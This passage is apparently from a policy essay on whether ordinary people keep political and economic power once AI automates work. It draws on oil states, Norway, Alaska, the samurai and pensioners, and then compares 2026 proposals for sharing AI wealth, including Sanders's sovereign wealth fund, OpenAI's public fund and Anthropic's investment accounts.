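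The first two steps have good historical support. Poor Athenians, for example, gained power because they rowed the warships. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where dictatorships invested in education and became democracies about two generations later. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* is more cautious, noting that scholars don't agree on a single theory of what caused democracy. It argues only that taxes, work and war gave citizens many ways to harm a government by refusing to cooperate.

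The process may not run in reverse, though, because people can keep a right long after the reason they won it has gone. Retired people do not lose the vote when they stop paying payroll taxes, and most voters in rich countries have never served in an army. English paupers did lose the vote when they took relief, but Parliament restored it without first finding a use for their labor.

### Why others expect governments to share the wealth

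In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, but still leave most people much better off. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in this being true. Their main evidence is that the share of national output developed countries spend on pensions, health care and other social programs rose from single digits in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent in the twenty-first. They doubt that rich people could stop this trend, arguing that rich people with that much power would have abolished progressive income taxes long ago.

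Optimists also cite child labor. Once machines had made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments built schools for them. But governments had a practical reason to educate children, who would grow up to be workers and taxpayers, so the example also fits the pessimists' view. Pessimists have more trouble explaining why governments spend so much on the old and the permanently disabled, most of whom will never work again.

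Social spending rose during the twentieth century as countries grew richer, but they also extended the vote, and workers formed unions and fought in mass armies, so we cannot infer the cause from the rise alone. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, attributes the welfare state to fear of socialist revolution. If he is right, spending grew both because countries could afford it and because workers posed a threat, and AI might remove that threat.

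A rising total can also hide cuts to particular groups. England sharply reduced poor relief after 1834, as it was becoming the world's richest industrial country. The United States cut cash aid to poor families after 1996, also while growing richer. In both countries, the people who lost money had little political influence, while American retirees kept their pensions.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, replied to Mechanize directly in *AI & Jobs*. He accepts that the long rise in social spending is hard to explain away, and points out that it continued as armies became smaller and relied more on technology. He therefore expects existing laws and habits to protect people for some time after full automation. But he thinks taxpayers support welfare partly because they work too and can imagine losing their own jobs. The owners of an automated economy would have no such experience, and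 might come to see everyone else as freeloaders and reduce their payments. People who could no longer strike would have little power to restore them.

One answer to Leicht is that AI could make food, medicine and housing so cheap that even a slightly generous elite would pay for everyone. Leicht doubts this because a government may cut something even when it costs very little, as the American government did with foreign aid, a tiny part of its budget. The recipients were foreigners who could not vote in American elections, so the example is better evidence of how a government treats people outside its political community than of how it treats those inside it.

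Barnett and colleagues compare humanity after full automation with the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, and citizens can retire at fifty with a pension of at least $5,700 a month. With AI, everyone could live on the labor of machines in the same way. Qatar is good evidence that people can live comfortably on others' work, but pessimists could also cite it as a warning, because Qataris cannot vote out their ruler.

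Kulveit and colleagues think state payments could make the political problem worse. If government payments replaced people's lost wages, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them economically. Blackstone had a similar worry about men who lived on the king's pensions. Kuwait's government has actually stripped people of the citizenship that entitles them to benefits.

### Oil did not leave most Saudis and Omanis poor

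Some writers on AI exaggerate how badly oil states treat their citizens. In *Position*, a paper in favor of taxing AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty" because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. A high average can hide mass poverty if a ruler keeps the money, as Equatorial Guinea's president has done. But Oman could hardly have brought its child mortality below a third of the Middle East average by 2010 if most of its families were destitute. Some Saudis are poor, and so are many foreign workers in both countries, but most citizens are not. Irwin and colleagues are closer to the truth about Venezuela, whose economy collapsed in the 2010s. Venezuelans had, however, been among the richest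 people in Latin America during earlier decades of oil production.

Drago and Laine recognize that public services grew quickly in Oman. Their leading example of the resource curse is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But unmined minerals bring a government no revenue, so they cannot have freed it from needing taxpayers. The Congo has also suffered colonial rule, dictatorship and a series of wars. We can learn little about the effects of oil or minerals by comparing it with Norway, because the two countries differ in so many other ways.

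The Gulf monarchies make a better comparison. They gave their citizens schools, hospitals and salaries but almost no power to change the government. If AI revenue had the same effect, people might live well and still have no way to object to what their rulers did.

### Where the AI profits would arise

Gulf governments sell most of their oil abroad, but an AI company with domestic customers needs those customers to have money. This might give ordinary people some economic power even without jobs, since consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy.

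Drago and Laine answer that companies could increasingly sell to one another, to governments and to a few very rich people. An AI company needs chips and electricity, and the chipmaker needs robots and land, but neither company has to sell to laid-off workers. Leicht adds that welfare payments would not give recipients power as customers. If the government stopped paying them, the taxpayers who had funded the payments could spend the money themselves, so total demand would be about the same.

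Governments would also have to replace the taxes they collect from workers. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of American government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent of Britain's. He cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that American taxes add about 25 percent to the cost of labor but only 5 percent to the cost of software and equipment.

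Suppose a government taxes wages at 25 percent and all other income at 5 percent, and automation then raises output tenfold but wages only slightly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 55 | 70 |
| Tax from wages | 13.75 | 17.5 |
| Tax from other income | 2.25 | 46.5 |
| Total tax | 16 | 64 |

Revenue quadruples, so the government can afford to pay people much more. But the share of its revenue that comes from wages falls from 86 percent to 27 percent, which is what worries the pessimists.

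The table also shows that the optimists' plan could require higher tax rates. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if output and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the United States could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. With about 270 million adults, this would cost some $40 trillion, or roughly three-quarters of the enlarged federal revenue. But in the table's example, revenue grows only fourfold at existing tax rates. To collect ten times as much, the government would have to raise the tax on other income from 5 to about 15 percent.

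Taxing capital income might be costly. Dorrell reports that economists at the International Monetary Fund modeled a 15 percent tax on capital income in Britain and found that households would lose more than twice as much income as the tax raised. The model does not describe a fully automated economy. A tax that fell only on economic rent would do much less damage, but nobody knows how much of AI's profit will be rent.

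Companies can also move profits more easily than they can move an oil field. Irwin and colleagues describe how multinational firms transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists relocation as one of the main arguments against taxing AI. Data centers are harder to move than software, but a company can choose where to build the next one. Oil-producing countries had a stronger position in the 1970s, when they took over wells that foreign companies could not move.

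AI is least like oil in countries that have no large AI company. If a firm in Lisbon replaces its bookkeepers with an American AI agent, Portugal loses the tax on their wages, and much of the profit goes to California. For the Portuguese government, AI would resemble an expensive import. It could tax what Portuguese customers buy, but it would not have so much easy revenue that it no longer needed its citizens.

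A country that does host these companies could become dependent on them. A government that got most of its revenue from five AI companies would need to keep them content, just as Charles I needed Parliament's consent to new taxes. Dorrell warns that such a government might respond to a narrower group of corporate interests. Oil monarchies have less of this problem because they own the oil.

Some critics object that oil is a poor comparison for AI. An oil field keeps most of its value while its owner does nothing, but an AI company that stopped improving its product would soon lose customers to a rival. Competition might therefore turn much of the gain from AI into lower prices. Drago and Laine base their comparison on other features: AI takes enormous amounts of capital, a few companies control it, and its owners do not need many workers. They also think AI could be worse than oil, because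 it will keep improving and will not run out. Gulf governments have tried to develop other industries partly because they expect demand for oil to fall, while a government that relies on revenue from AI might never feel that pressure. But competition between AI companies would still reduce the profits that such a government could draw on.

### Could AI policing remove the threat of revolt?

Oil-rich rulers such as Oman's tended to share more when a left-wing movement threatened to overthrow them, which leaves some hope even for people who have no vote. Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on it:

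- The ruler would still have no economic reason to invest in his people.
- He could take the benefits away once the danger had passed.
- AI surveillance and cheap, effective drones could let him find and defeat nearly any rebellion.

The Gulf cases weaken the second reason. Oman's government has kept paying for schools and hospitals in the half century since it defeated the rebels. But it may have done so because it feared a new revolt, in which case the argument depends entirely on the third reason.

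Every historical ruler needed people to serve in the army, and rulers have often lost power when their soldiers would no longer fight for them. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money and a large, well-equipped army, but his government fell in February 1979 after his generals declared the army neutral. Kulveit and colleagues count soldiers' ability to refuse orders among the main ways that ordinary people restrain a government. Machines that always obeyed would remove that restraint. They might also let a government predict protests and stop them before they grew. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* discusses this danger, along with job losses that would leave people too poor to resist.

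The samurai are the nearest precedent. Japan's government abolished their stipends, and defeated those who rebelled, only after it had built a conscript army. The samurai were a twentieth of the population, but a government with reliable AI soldiers could stop payments to everyone and defeat those who rebelled.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Enemies could hack a state's AI systems or use AI agents of their own. Autonomous agents would not feel the loyalty or sense of honor that such governments try to instill in people, and automation would leave rulers with many unemployed and angry citizens.

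This is plausible, but people are not necessarily freer when their ruler is insecure. In AD 41, officers of the Roman emperor Caligula's guard murdered him. The guard then chose Claudius to replace him, and Romans did not get their elections back. If someone broke into a dictator's automated army, a general, an engineer or a foreign government would be most likely to benefit.

### Democracies that already had elections

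For the United States and Europe, Norway is a closer parallel than Oman. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, pointed out that when Norway discovered oil it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an effective bureaucracy, little corruption and a critical press. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* found that Norway's government was still highly accountable in 2025, although inequality was rising and trust in institutions was falling. Studies also suggest that oil discoveries did little political harm in countries that were already strong democracies.

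Drago and Laine accept this and think autocracies are likely to succumb to the curse, but they doubt that many countries can meet Norway's standard. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a recent count found 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, the first time in twenty years that autocracies were in the majority. The average person in 2024 lived under about the same level of democracy as in 1985. But where AI companies are based matters more than these totals. Most of the leading companies are in the United States, which has competitive national elections, or China, which does not.

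But Norway still depended on its people throughout the oil boom, when most adults had jobs and paid high taxes. We can therefore learn from Norway that an established democracy can manage a large windfall, but not how one would fare if the windfall also replaced its workers.

Alaska came closer to living on rent alone. In the early 1980s it had no income tax and depended on oil almost as heavily as Kuwait has. Alaskans kept electing their governors and voting them out. But Alaska is part of a much larger democracy. A governor who tried to close the Legislature by decree, as an emir could close Kuwait's parliament, would soon have faced a federal court. A national government that lived on AI revenue would have no such authority above it.

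Kulveit and colleagues also worry about a decline that might not show up in measures of democracy. Politicians could still win office in fair elections but rely on AI systems to write laws and run departments, until neither they nor the voters understood what the government was doing. None of the older cases tests this. In Norway, for example, the spending limit on the oil fund can be stated in one sentence, so voters could argue about it.

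### Who would be the samurai?

Carvalho compares people displaced by AI with the samurai, whose skill with a sword was useless against conscripts with modern rifles. The comparison fits the loss of useful skills and status, but it fits the loss of income less well, because the samurai kept their stipends for generations when no one needed them to fight.

The share of people receiving support could also differ. The samurai were a small minority who lived on what everyone else paid. If AI replaced most workers, the majority would need payments, and a small group of owners would fund them. The owners would then be the ones living without work, like the French nobles of the 1780s. Voters might ask what the owners did for their income, as peasants had asked about their lords.

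*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if people keep AI systems under control, all the income from AI will still go to humans, who will own the machines or can tax them. It therefore considers it much more likely that a few owners, executives and officials will become too powerful than that all of humanity will lose control. But it agrees that governments would have less reason to serve everyone else.

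A majority with working elections could tax such owners heavily. The French peasants had more leverage because they could stop paying the dues, while displaced workers would have only their votes to withhold. But owners might protect their income by controlling the legislature, as the English landlords did, and they would have a strong motive to gain that control before anyone proposed the tax.

Pensioners are the most encouraging precedent. They have stopped working and nobody expects them to start again, yet they have kept their incomes in nearly every rich democracy. The Political Quarterly describes their relative prosperity as a political achievement, and finds only mixed evidence that older voters in Britain have tilted the economy in their own favor. Pensioners also owe their success to younger voters, who are reluctant to cut pensions because they have parents and most expect to retire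 themselves.

Workers displaced by AI could count on the same support only if people who still had jobs thought they might lose theirs next. The first to be displaced, perhaps translators, would be a small minority of voters. The employed majority might treat them the way it treats other unemployed people, with modest benefits and a requirement to look for another job. If a government set strict rules at that stage, those rules would also apply to workers displaced later. Once displaced workers were a majority, they would have the votes to change the rules, provided that elections still decided them.

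*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that most work on this problem can wait, because a gradual change would give people time to understand it and respond. Leicht thinks that slow decline would give too little warning, and that people might notice it only after they had lost the power to reverse it. Alaska and Kuwait suggest that whether people can respond in time depends on whether they lose income or political power first. Kuwaitis lost their parliament in a single day, whereas Alaskans, whose dividend has been cut repeatedly since 2016, could at each election have chosen legislators who would restore it.

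## How do current plans for sharing AI wealth measure up?

No current plan for sharing AI wealth would replace more than a small part of American wages. The most ambitious, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, would at first pay each American about $1,000 a year, roughly what Alaskans received in 2025. The plans also differ on whether people have a right to the money and who should control the companies that supply it.

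### The main proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that the tax would cover companies with more than $200 million in sales from AI, including data centers and advanced robotics. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate its AI business from them. The stock would go into a sovereign wealth fund, and a federal commission would vote the shares. Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent a year would give "everyone in America" more than $1,000. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)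 described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had published its own ideas in April. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes its plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the initial money would come from, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory."

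In July, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI had discussed donating 1 to 5 percent of its shares to the government. It is unclear whether that offer still stands, because *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical essay on these plans, cites a later newspaper report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately rejected the idea.

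Altman used to be better known for supporting a basic income, and he helped fund the American trial that paid people $1,000 a month. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he turned to shared ownership. Large companies would give a national fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year, landowners would pay a tax on private land, and the fund would distribute the proceeds to all adults. If the fund kept the shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about twenty-seven. A single donation of 5 percent would equal only two years of those share contributions.

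Anthropic has proposed different measures for different levels of job loss. With unemployment near 5 percent, Anthropic (2026) would expand investment accounts to cover all working-age adults as well as children, and allow them to be funded with shares in AI companies. Near 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance. If unemployment exceeded anything in modern experience, the options would include a basic income and public funds with stakes in AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company admits that it is less certain what to do in that case.

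Sanders has cited Anthropic as a supporter of national AI funds. But Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed such funds among other people's ideas, which it said were not necessarily the company's own positions.

Anthropic's accounts would build on an existing program. Under a 2025 law, the federal government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. Brad Gerstner, a technology investor who campaigned for these accounts, has encouraged companies and rich people to donate to them. Michael and Susan Dell made the largest such gift, pledging $6.25 billion, or $250 each for 25 million children. An AI company could not add its own shares, because the accounts can hold only index funds, which spread money across many companies.

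President Trump has not chosen a plan. In June 2026 he said AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, and promised that "the public will become very rich." When TIME asked him in October about taking a national share, he answered, "I might." His administration has acquired stakes in as many as thirty companies, by Cameron's count, but it does not pay the public a dividend from them.

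In Britain, the Labour member of Parliament Liam Byrne has suggested a National AI Dividend Fund, though it is not government policy. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes that the public take a share of the gains when its money, infrastructure or data helps AI companies make a profit. Byrne hopes this would make people more willing to accept data centers and use AI at work.

The table compares the three American plans that have the most detail.

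| | Sanders's fund | OpenAI's fund | Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground of the claim | AI companies used humanity's knowledge | Everyone should share in AI's growth | Everyone should have a stake in AI's growth |
| Membership rule | "Everyone in America" | Every citizen | Americans, in stages |
| Protection against cuts | The fund cannot sell its shares, but Congress controls payments | Left for lawmakers to decide | The money belongs to the account holder |
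| Ordinary taxes | Continue | Shift from wages toward capital | Continue, with new taxes if jobs disappear |
| Who votes the shares | A federal commission | Left for lawmakers to decide | Usually the managers of index funds |

### What it would take to replace a tenth of wages

At a payout of 5 percent a year, Sanders's $7 trillion fund would distribute $350 billion annually, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of about 343 million Americans. Wages came to almost $12 trillion in 2024, or about $35,000 per person, counting children and others who did not work. The dividend would therefore replace about 3 percent of wages. Smaller stakes would pay much less, as the following calculations show using the same payout rate.

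| Fund | Size | Yearly payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, if the company is worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $7 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | $100 |
| 50% of those companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,000 |
| Enough to replace a tenth of wages | $24 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $3,500 |
| Enough to replace all wages | $240 trillion | $12 trillion | $35,000 |

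A $24 trillion fund is conceivable. Sanders's estimate implies that the companies are now worth about $14 trillion. If their value grew by 15 percent a year, a half stake would be worth $24 trillion in about nine years. But if the fund spent only 3 percent a year, as Norway's more cautious rule allows, it would need $40 trillion to pay out the same amount.

Equal payments would also do little for the people who had lost their wages. If a tenth of all wages disappeared and the government paid out $1.2 trillion in equal shares, a bookkeeper who had lost a $70,000 salary would receive $3,500, the same as a surgeon who still had a job. The government could help the bookkeeper much more by paying only the unemployed, but then officials would have to decide who qualified.

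Sanders's fund might not have $350 billion in cash to distribute. Roll Call reports that the bill would forbid the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Cameron points out that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits, and that 5 percent is about ten times the usual rate. At half a percent, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per American.

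The commission could use its votes to press for larger payments. But shareholders normally receive the same amount per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total to send the fund $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms do not yet make a profit.

### How large is the AI surplus?

The $7 trillion figure depends on the profits investors expect. AI's effect on the economy so far is much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centers had raised America's GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, 0.6 percent is about $190 billion a year, little more than half of what Sanders's fund is supposed to pay out.

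The $190 billion measures extra activity from construction and rising share prices. It does not show that AI produces more than it costs, so it is not a surplus that a government could simply share. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large."

Profits are also hard to judge. Prospect notes that the chipmaker Nvidia invests in AI companies, which then use the money to buy its chips, so some of the boom may be money moving between a few firms. Anthropic reported a profit for the second quarter of 2026, but many industry watchers suspected it of managing its accounts carefully before its public offering. The surplus could still become very large, but a government that promised a generous dividend now would be committing money that AI has not yet generated.

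### Whose wealth is it?

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from the accumulated knowledge of humanity, which he calls a public resource more valuable than oil. Douglas and Simon made similar arguments about all modern wealth. Sanders adds that the companies "essentially" stole the work of writers, artists and scientists by using it without permission or payment.

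His two arguments support different payments. If companies stole particular people's work, they owe most to the people whose books and code they used, and nothing to someone who never published anything. An equal dividend makes sense only if the knowledge was a common inheritance. Neither argument justifies setting the public's share at half.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take shares from private companies. Sanders would answer that the companies took a public resource first. But Alaska could charge for its oil before anyone pumped it, whereas these companies have already trained their models. Their shareholders would probably challenge the tax in court as a seizure of property without compensation.

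Byrne's plan is closer to what Norway and Alaska did, because Britain would be charging for something it still controls. AI companies need electricity, land and planning permission, and Byrne says Britain has told firms such as Microsoft that some sites may wait until 2033 for a grid connection. A company might well give up shares to be connected sooner. The state could then claim a share without proving that AI depends on humanity's knowledge. But companies would pay no more than the help was worth to them, and they could build elsewhere if Britain asked for too much.

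OpenAI and Anthropic emphasize the benefits of sharing growth more than any debt they owe. Anthropic has said it is willing to pay its "fair share" if AI companies make transformative profits, according to The Decoder. Paine, by contrast, insisted that the payments he proposed were a right, not charity. The public would own any shares donated to it, but would have no claim to further donations.

### Who would receive a share?

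A claim based on humanity's knowledge ought to include people outside the United States. If Sanders's fund divided its $350 billion among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year. OpenAI wrote that solutions "must ultimately be global," The Decoder reported, but its proposed fund would pay citizens of one country.

The practical reply is that Congress can tax American companies but cannot run a worldwide dividend, and that other governments can tax AI themselves. That might satisfy a country whose people spend a lot on AI, but it would not help a poor country whose language and literature went into training the models but whose people can't afford enough AI to yield much tax revenue.

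Even within the United States, it is unclear who would qualify. Sanders's office promises payments to "everyone in America," while Roll Call describes payments to "taxpayers," which could leave out many poor people. OpenAI's word "citizen" would exclude millions of permanent residents who work and pay taxes. As payments grow, the remaining recipients gain more from excluding others. Removing a tenth of the recipients would add $111 to each remaining person's $1,000 dividend, but nearly $3,900 to a $35,000 dividend. Congress also has more freedom than Alaska to exclude noncitizens, because the Supreme Court has long allowed the federal government to treat them differently in its benefit programs.

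Anthropic would start with young adults entering the workforce and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. In a recession, it would also consider monthly payments to people who had exhausted their unemployment benefits or had never found a first job after "some period of documented search." These payments would help graduates with no work record, whom ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out, but the graduates would have to keep proving that they were looking for work.

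### Could later governments cut the payments?

Sanders's bill would protect the fund's shares better than its dividend. The bill bans selling the shares or using the fund to bail out AI companies. But it authorizes "annual appropriations" for the payments, so Congress would have to approve the money each year. Alaska's dividend has the same weakness, but the state's constitution protects the fund's principal. By contrast, a later Congress could repeal Sanders's ban on sales by ordinary law.

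Sanders also wants to use the fund's earnings for health care, education and housing as it grows. Those services would compete with the dividend, as Alaska's schools do now. A combined fund might have more defenders, because people who valued the services would also want to protect it, but they might not defend the cash payments.

Investment accounts would be harder to cut because the money in them belongs to individuals. The samurai's bonds had the same advantage over their stipends. But owners can spend an account only once. A deposit of $1,000 that earned 5 percent a year after inflation would be worth about $2,400 after eighteen years, which might pay for a training course but could not replace a salary. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts alone could not make up for permanent job losses that came soon. Each generation would also need new deposits, and a later government could stop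 making them.

DeHaven notes that Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but that an executive order cannot establish one.

### What would happen to ordinary taxes?

Sanders would add his stock tax to the existing system, so most Americans would still pay income tax. OpenAI proposes larger changes. It suggests that governments rely more on taxes on capital, including corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns," and consider taxing automated labor (quoted in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI worries that payroll tax revenue, which funds Social Security, would shrink if AI replaced workers.

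Taxing capital might keep Social Security solvent but weaken one of its political defenses, because retirees could less easily say they had paid for their pensions if the money came mainly from taxes on AI companies.

The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, would go further. *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Khosla's plan to abolish federal income tax for the more than 100 million Americans who earn less than $100,000. The plan would pay for this by taxing capital gains, the profits from selling assets, at the same rates as wages. Many families would have more money but less direct reason to watch government spending. They would still pay sales taxes, and payroll taxes unless Congress changed those too, so they would not be in the position of Gulf citizens.

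Another possibility is to tax AI use. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax on these sales. The tax would apply where customers use AI, so Portugal could tax a California company's sales to customers in Portugal.

Irwin and colleagues would apply their token tax only to final consumers and exempt AI services that businesses buy, so as not to discourage investment. This exemption would leave much AI use untaxed. An accounting firm that replaced its bookkeepers with AI agents would pay no token tax on them, although its customers might pay a general sales tax. If consumers spent $100 billion a year on AI directly, a 10 percent tax would raise $10 billion, or about $29 per American. Revenue would also fall as competition lowered AI prices,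 unless people bought enough additional AI to make up the difference.

Anthropic's 2025 list included a value-added tax, which would tax AI's output through everything people buy. Nearly everyone would still pay some tax, including people living on a dividend. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest taxing AI hardware later, if AI systems become major consumers of resources and human spending no longer provides a broad enough tax base.

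### Who would vote the shares?

Under Sanders's bill, the president would nominate the seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They could vote to block decisions they thought would harm Americans, including those likely to cause widespread job losses. With half the votes, they could stop a company's plans, but they would need support from other shareholders to pass their own.

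DeHaven thinks the government cannot regulate companies fairly if it owns part of them, since it also investigates them, buys from them and can prosecute them. Prospect suggests this might explain why Altman would offer 5 percent of OpenAI. A government that owned valuable AI shares might hesitate to impose strict safety rules, or might ban cheaper Chinese competitors.

The conflict could be worse under Sanders's plan because voters would share it. Americans who received $1,000 a year from AI companies might oppose safety measures that lowered the companies' share prices, just as Hammond expected Alaskans to defend their fund. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but each time the commissioners did so, they might also reduce everyone's payment.

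Supporters of public ownership reply that shares would give the public a say it now lacks. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends." The government that regulates AI companies also already has an interest in their profits, because it taxes corporate income at 21 percent, though owning half of the companies would make that interest much larger.

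Cameron asks why Congress would not regulate AI by law instead of buying influence through shares. Laws apply even to companies the government does not own, and courts can review how officials enforce them. A commissioner's vote at a private company would be harder to challenge. If a president filled the commission with loyalists, the White House might gain more control over powerful AI systems without the public gaining any.

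The Trump administration's existing stakes in companies show that owning shares does not always bring control. The government agreed to vote its Intel shares with the company's board on most matters, while its "golden share" in US Steel pays nothing but lets the president veto certain decisions. Anthropic's accounts would not give the government these powers, but index fund managers would usually vote the shares, leaving account holders with almost no say.

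### What if AI shares crash or the companies leave?

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is true only in that the government would owe nobody money. If the shares fell by half and stayed there, the fund would shrink to $3.5 trillion and the dividend to about $500. The bill bases payments on the average market value of the shares, so the dividend would fall more gradually than the share price, but a lasting drop would still reduce it.

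AI shares can be volatile. Anthropic raised a record sum in its public offering in November 2026, and its shares fell below the offer price within a week. By December 4 they were about 45 percent above it, Fortune reported. Norway limits this risk by investing in thousands of companies around the world, and OpenAI's proposed fund would also invest beyond AI. Sanders's fund would hold shares only in AI companies and could not sell them to buy others.

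A fund concentrated in AI has one advantage. If AI replaced many workers and made its owners rich, the fund would grow just when people needed it. If AI disappointed investors, fewer people would need the money. But competition could force AI companies to charge so little that they earned small profits even while their products replaced millions of workers.

A government that demanded half of every large AI company might also drive some of them abroad. Even if they stayed, investors might value them less because they expected further taxes or government interference, so the fund could be worth well under $7 trillion. Cameron considers this likely because Sanders has said he wants the power to slow the industry down.

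The bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax, and the companies would still want American customers. Protecting new companies would be harder. According to Newsday, the tax applies to any AI firm once its annual AI sales reach $200 million. A start-up with sales of $199 million would owe nothing, but it would lose half its stock if it sold another $1 million of services. Its founders might limit sales, sell the company or start the next one in another country. Under Altman's yearly 2.5 percent, a company would lose less at once, though investors would still take all the future payments into account.

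### What Americans say about public ownership

Polls suggest that the idea is popular. In a survey of 1,690 American adults by the research firm Verasight, 69 percent favored transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies to a publicly controlled fund (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). Support was 64 percent when Verasight linked the proposal to Sanders, so it did not simply reflect his popularity.

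The wording of such questions affects the answers. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the same result as support for "forcing" companies to hand over their stock, which sounds harsher than a transfer. Americans have given very different answers when asked about "welfare" and about "assistance to the poor." Many people own AI shares through their pension funds, and some might change their minds if the question included a reminder that their savings could lose value.

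In the same Verasight poll, only 30 percent trusted the government more than leading AI developers to judge whether a model was safe to release. Many people who want the public to own half of these companies therefore have little confidence in the officials who would vote the shares.
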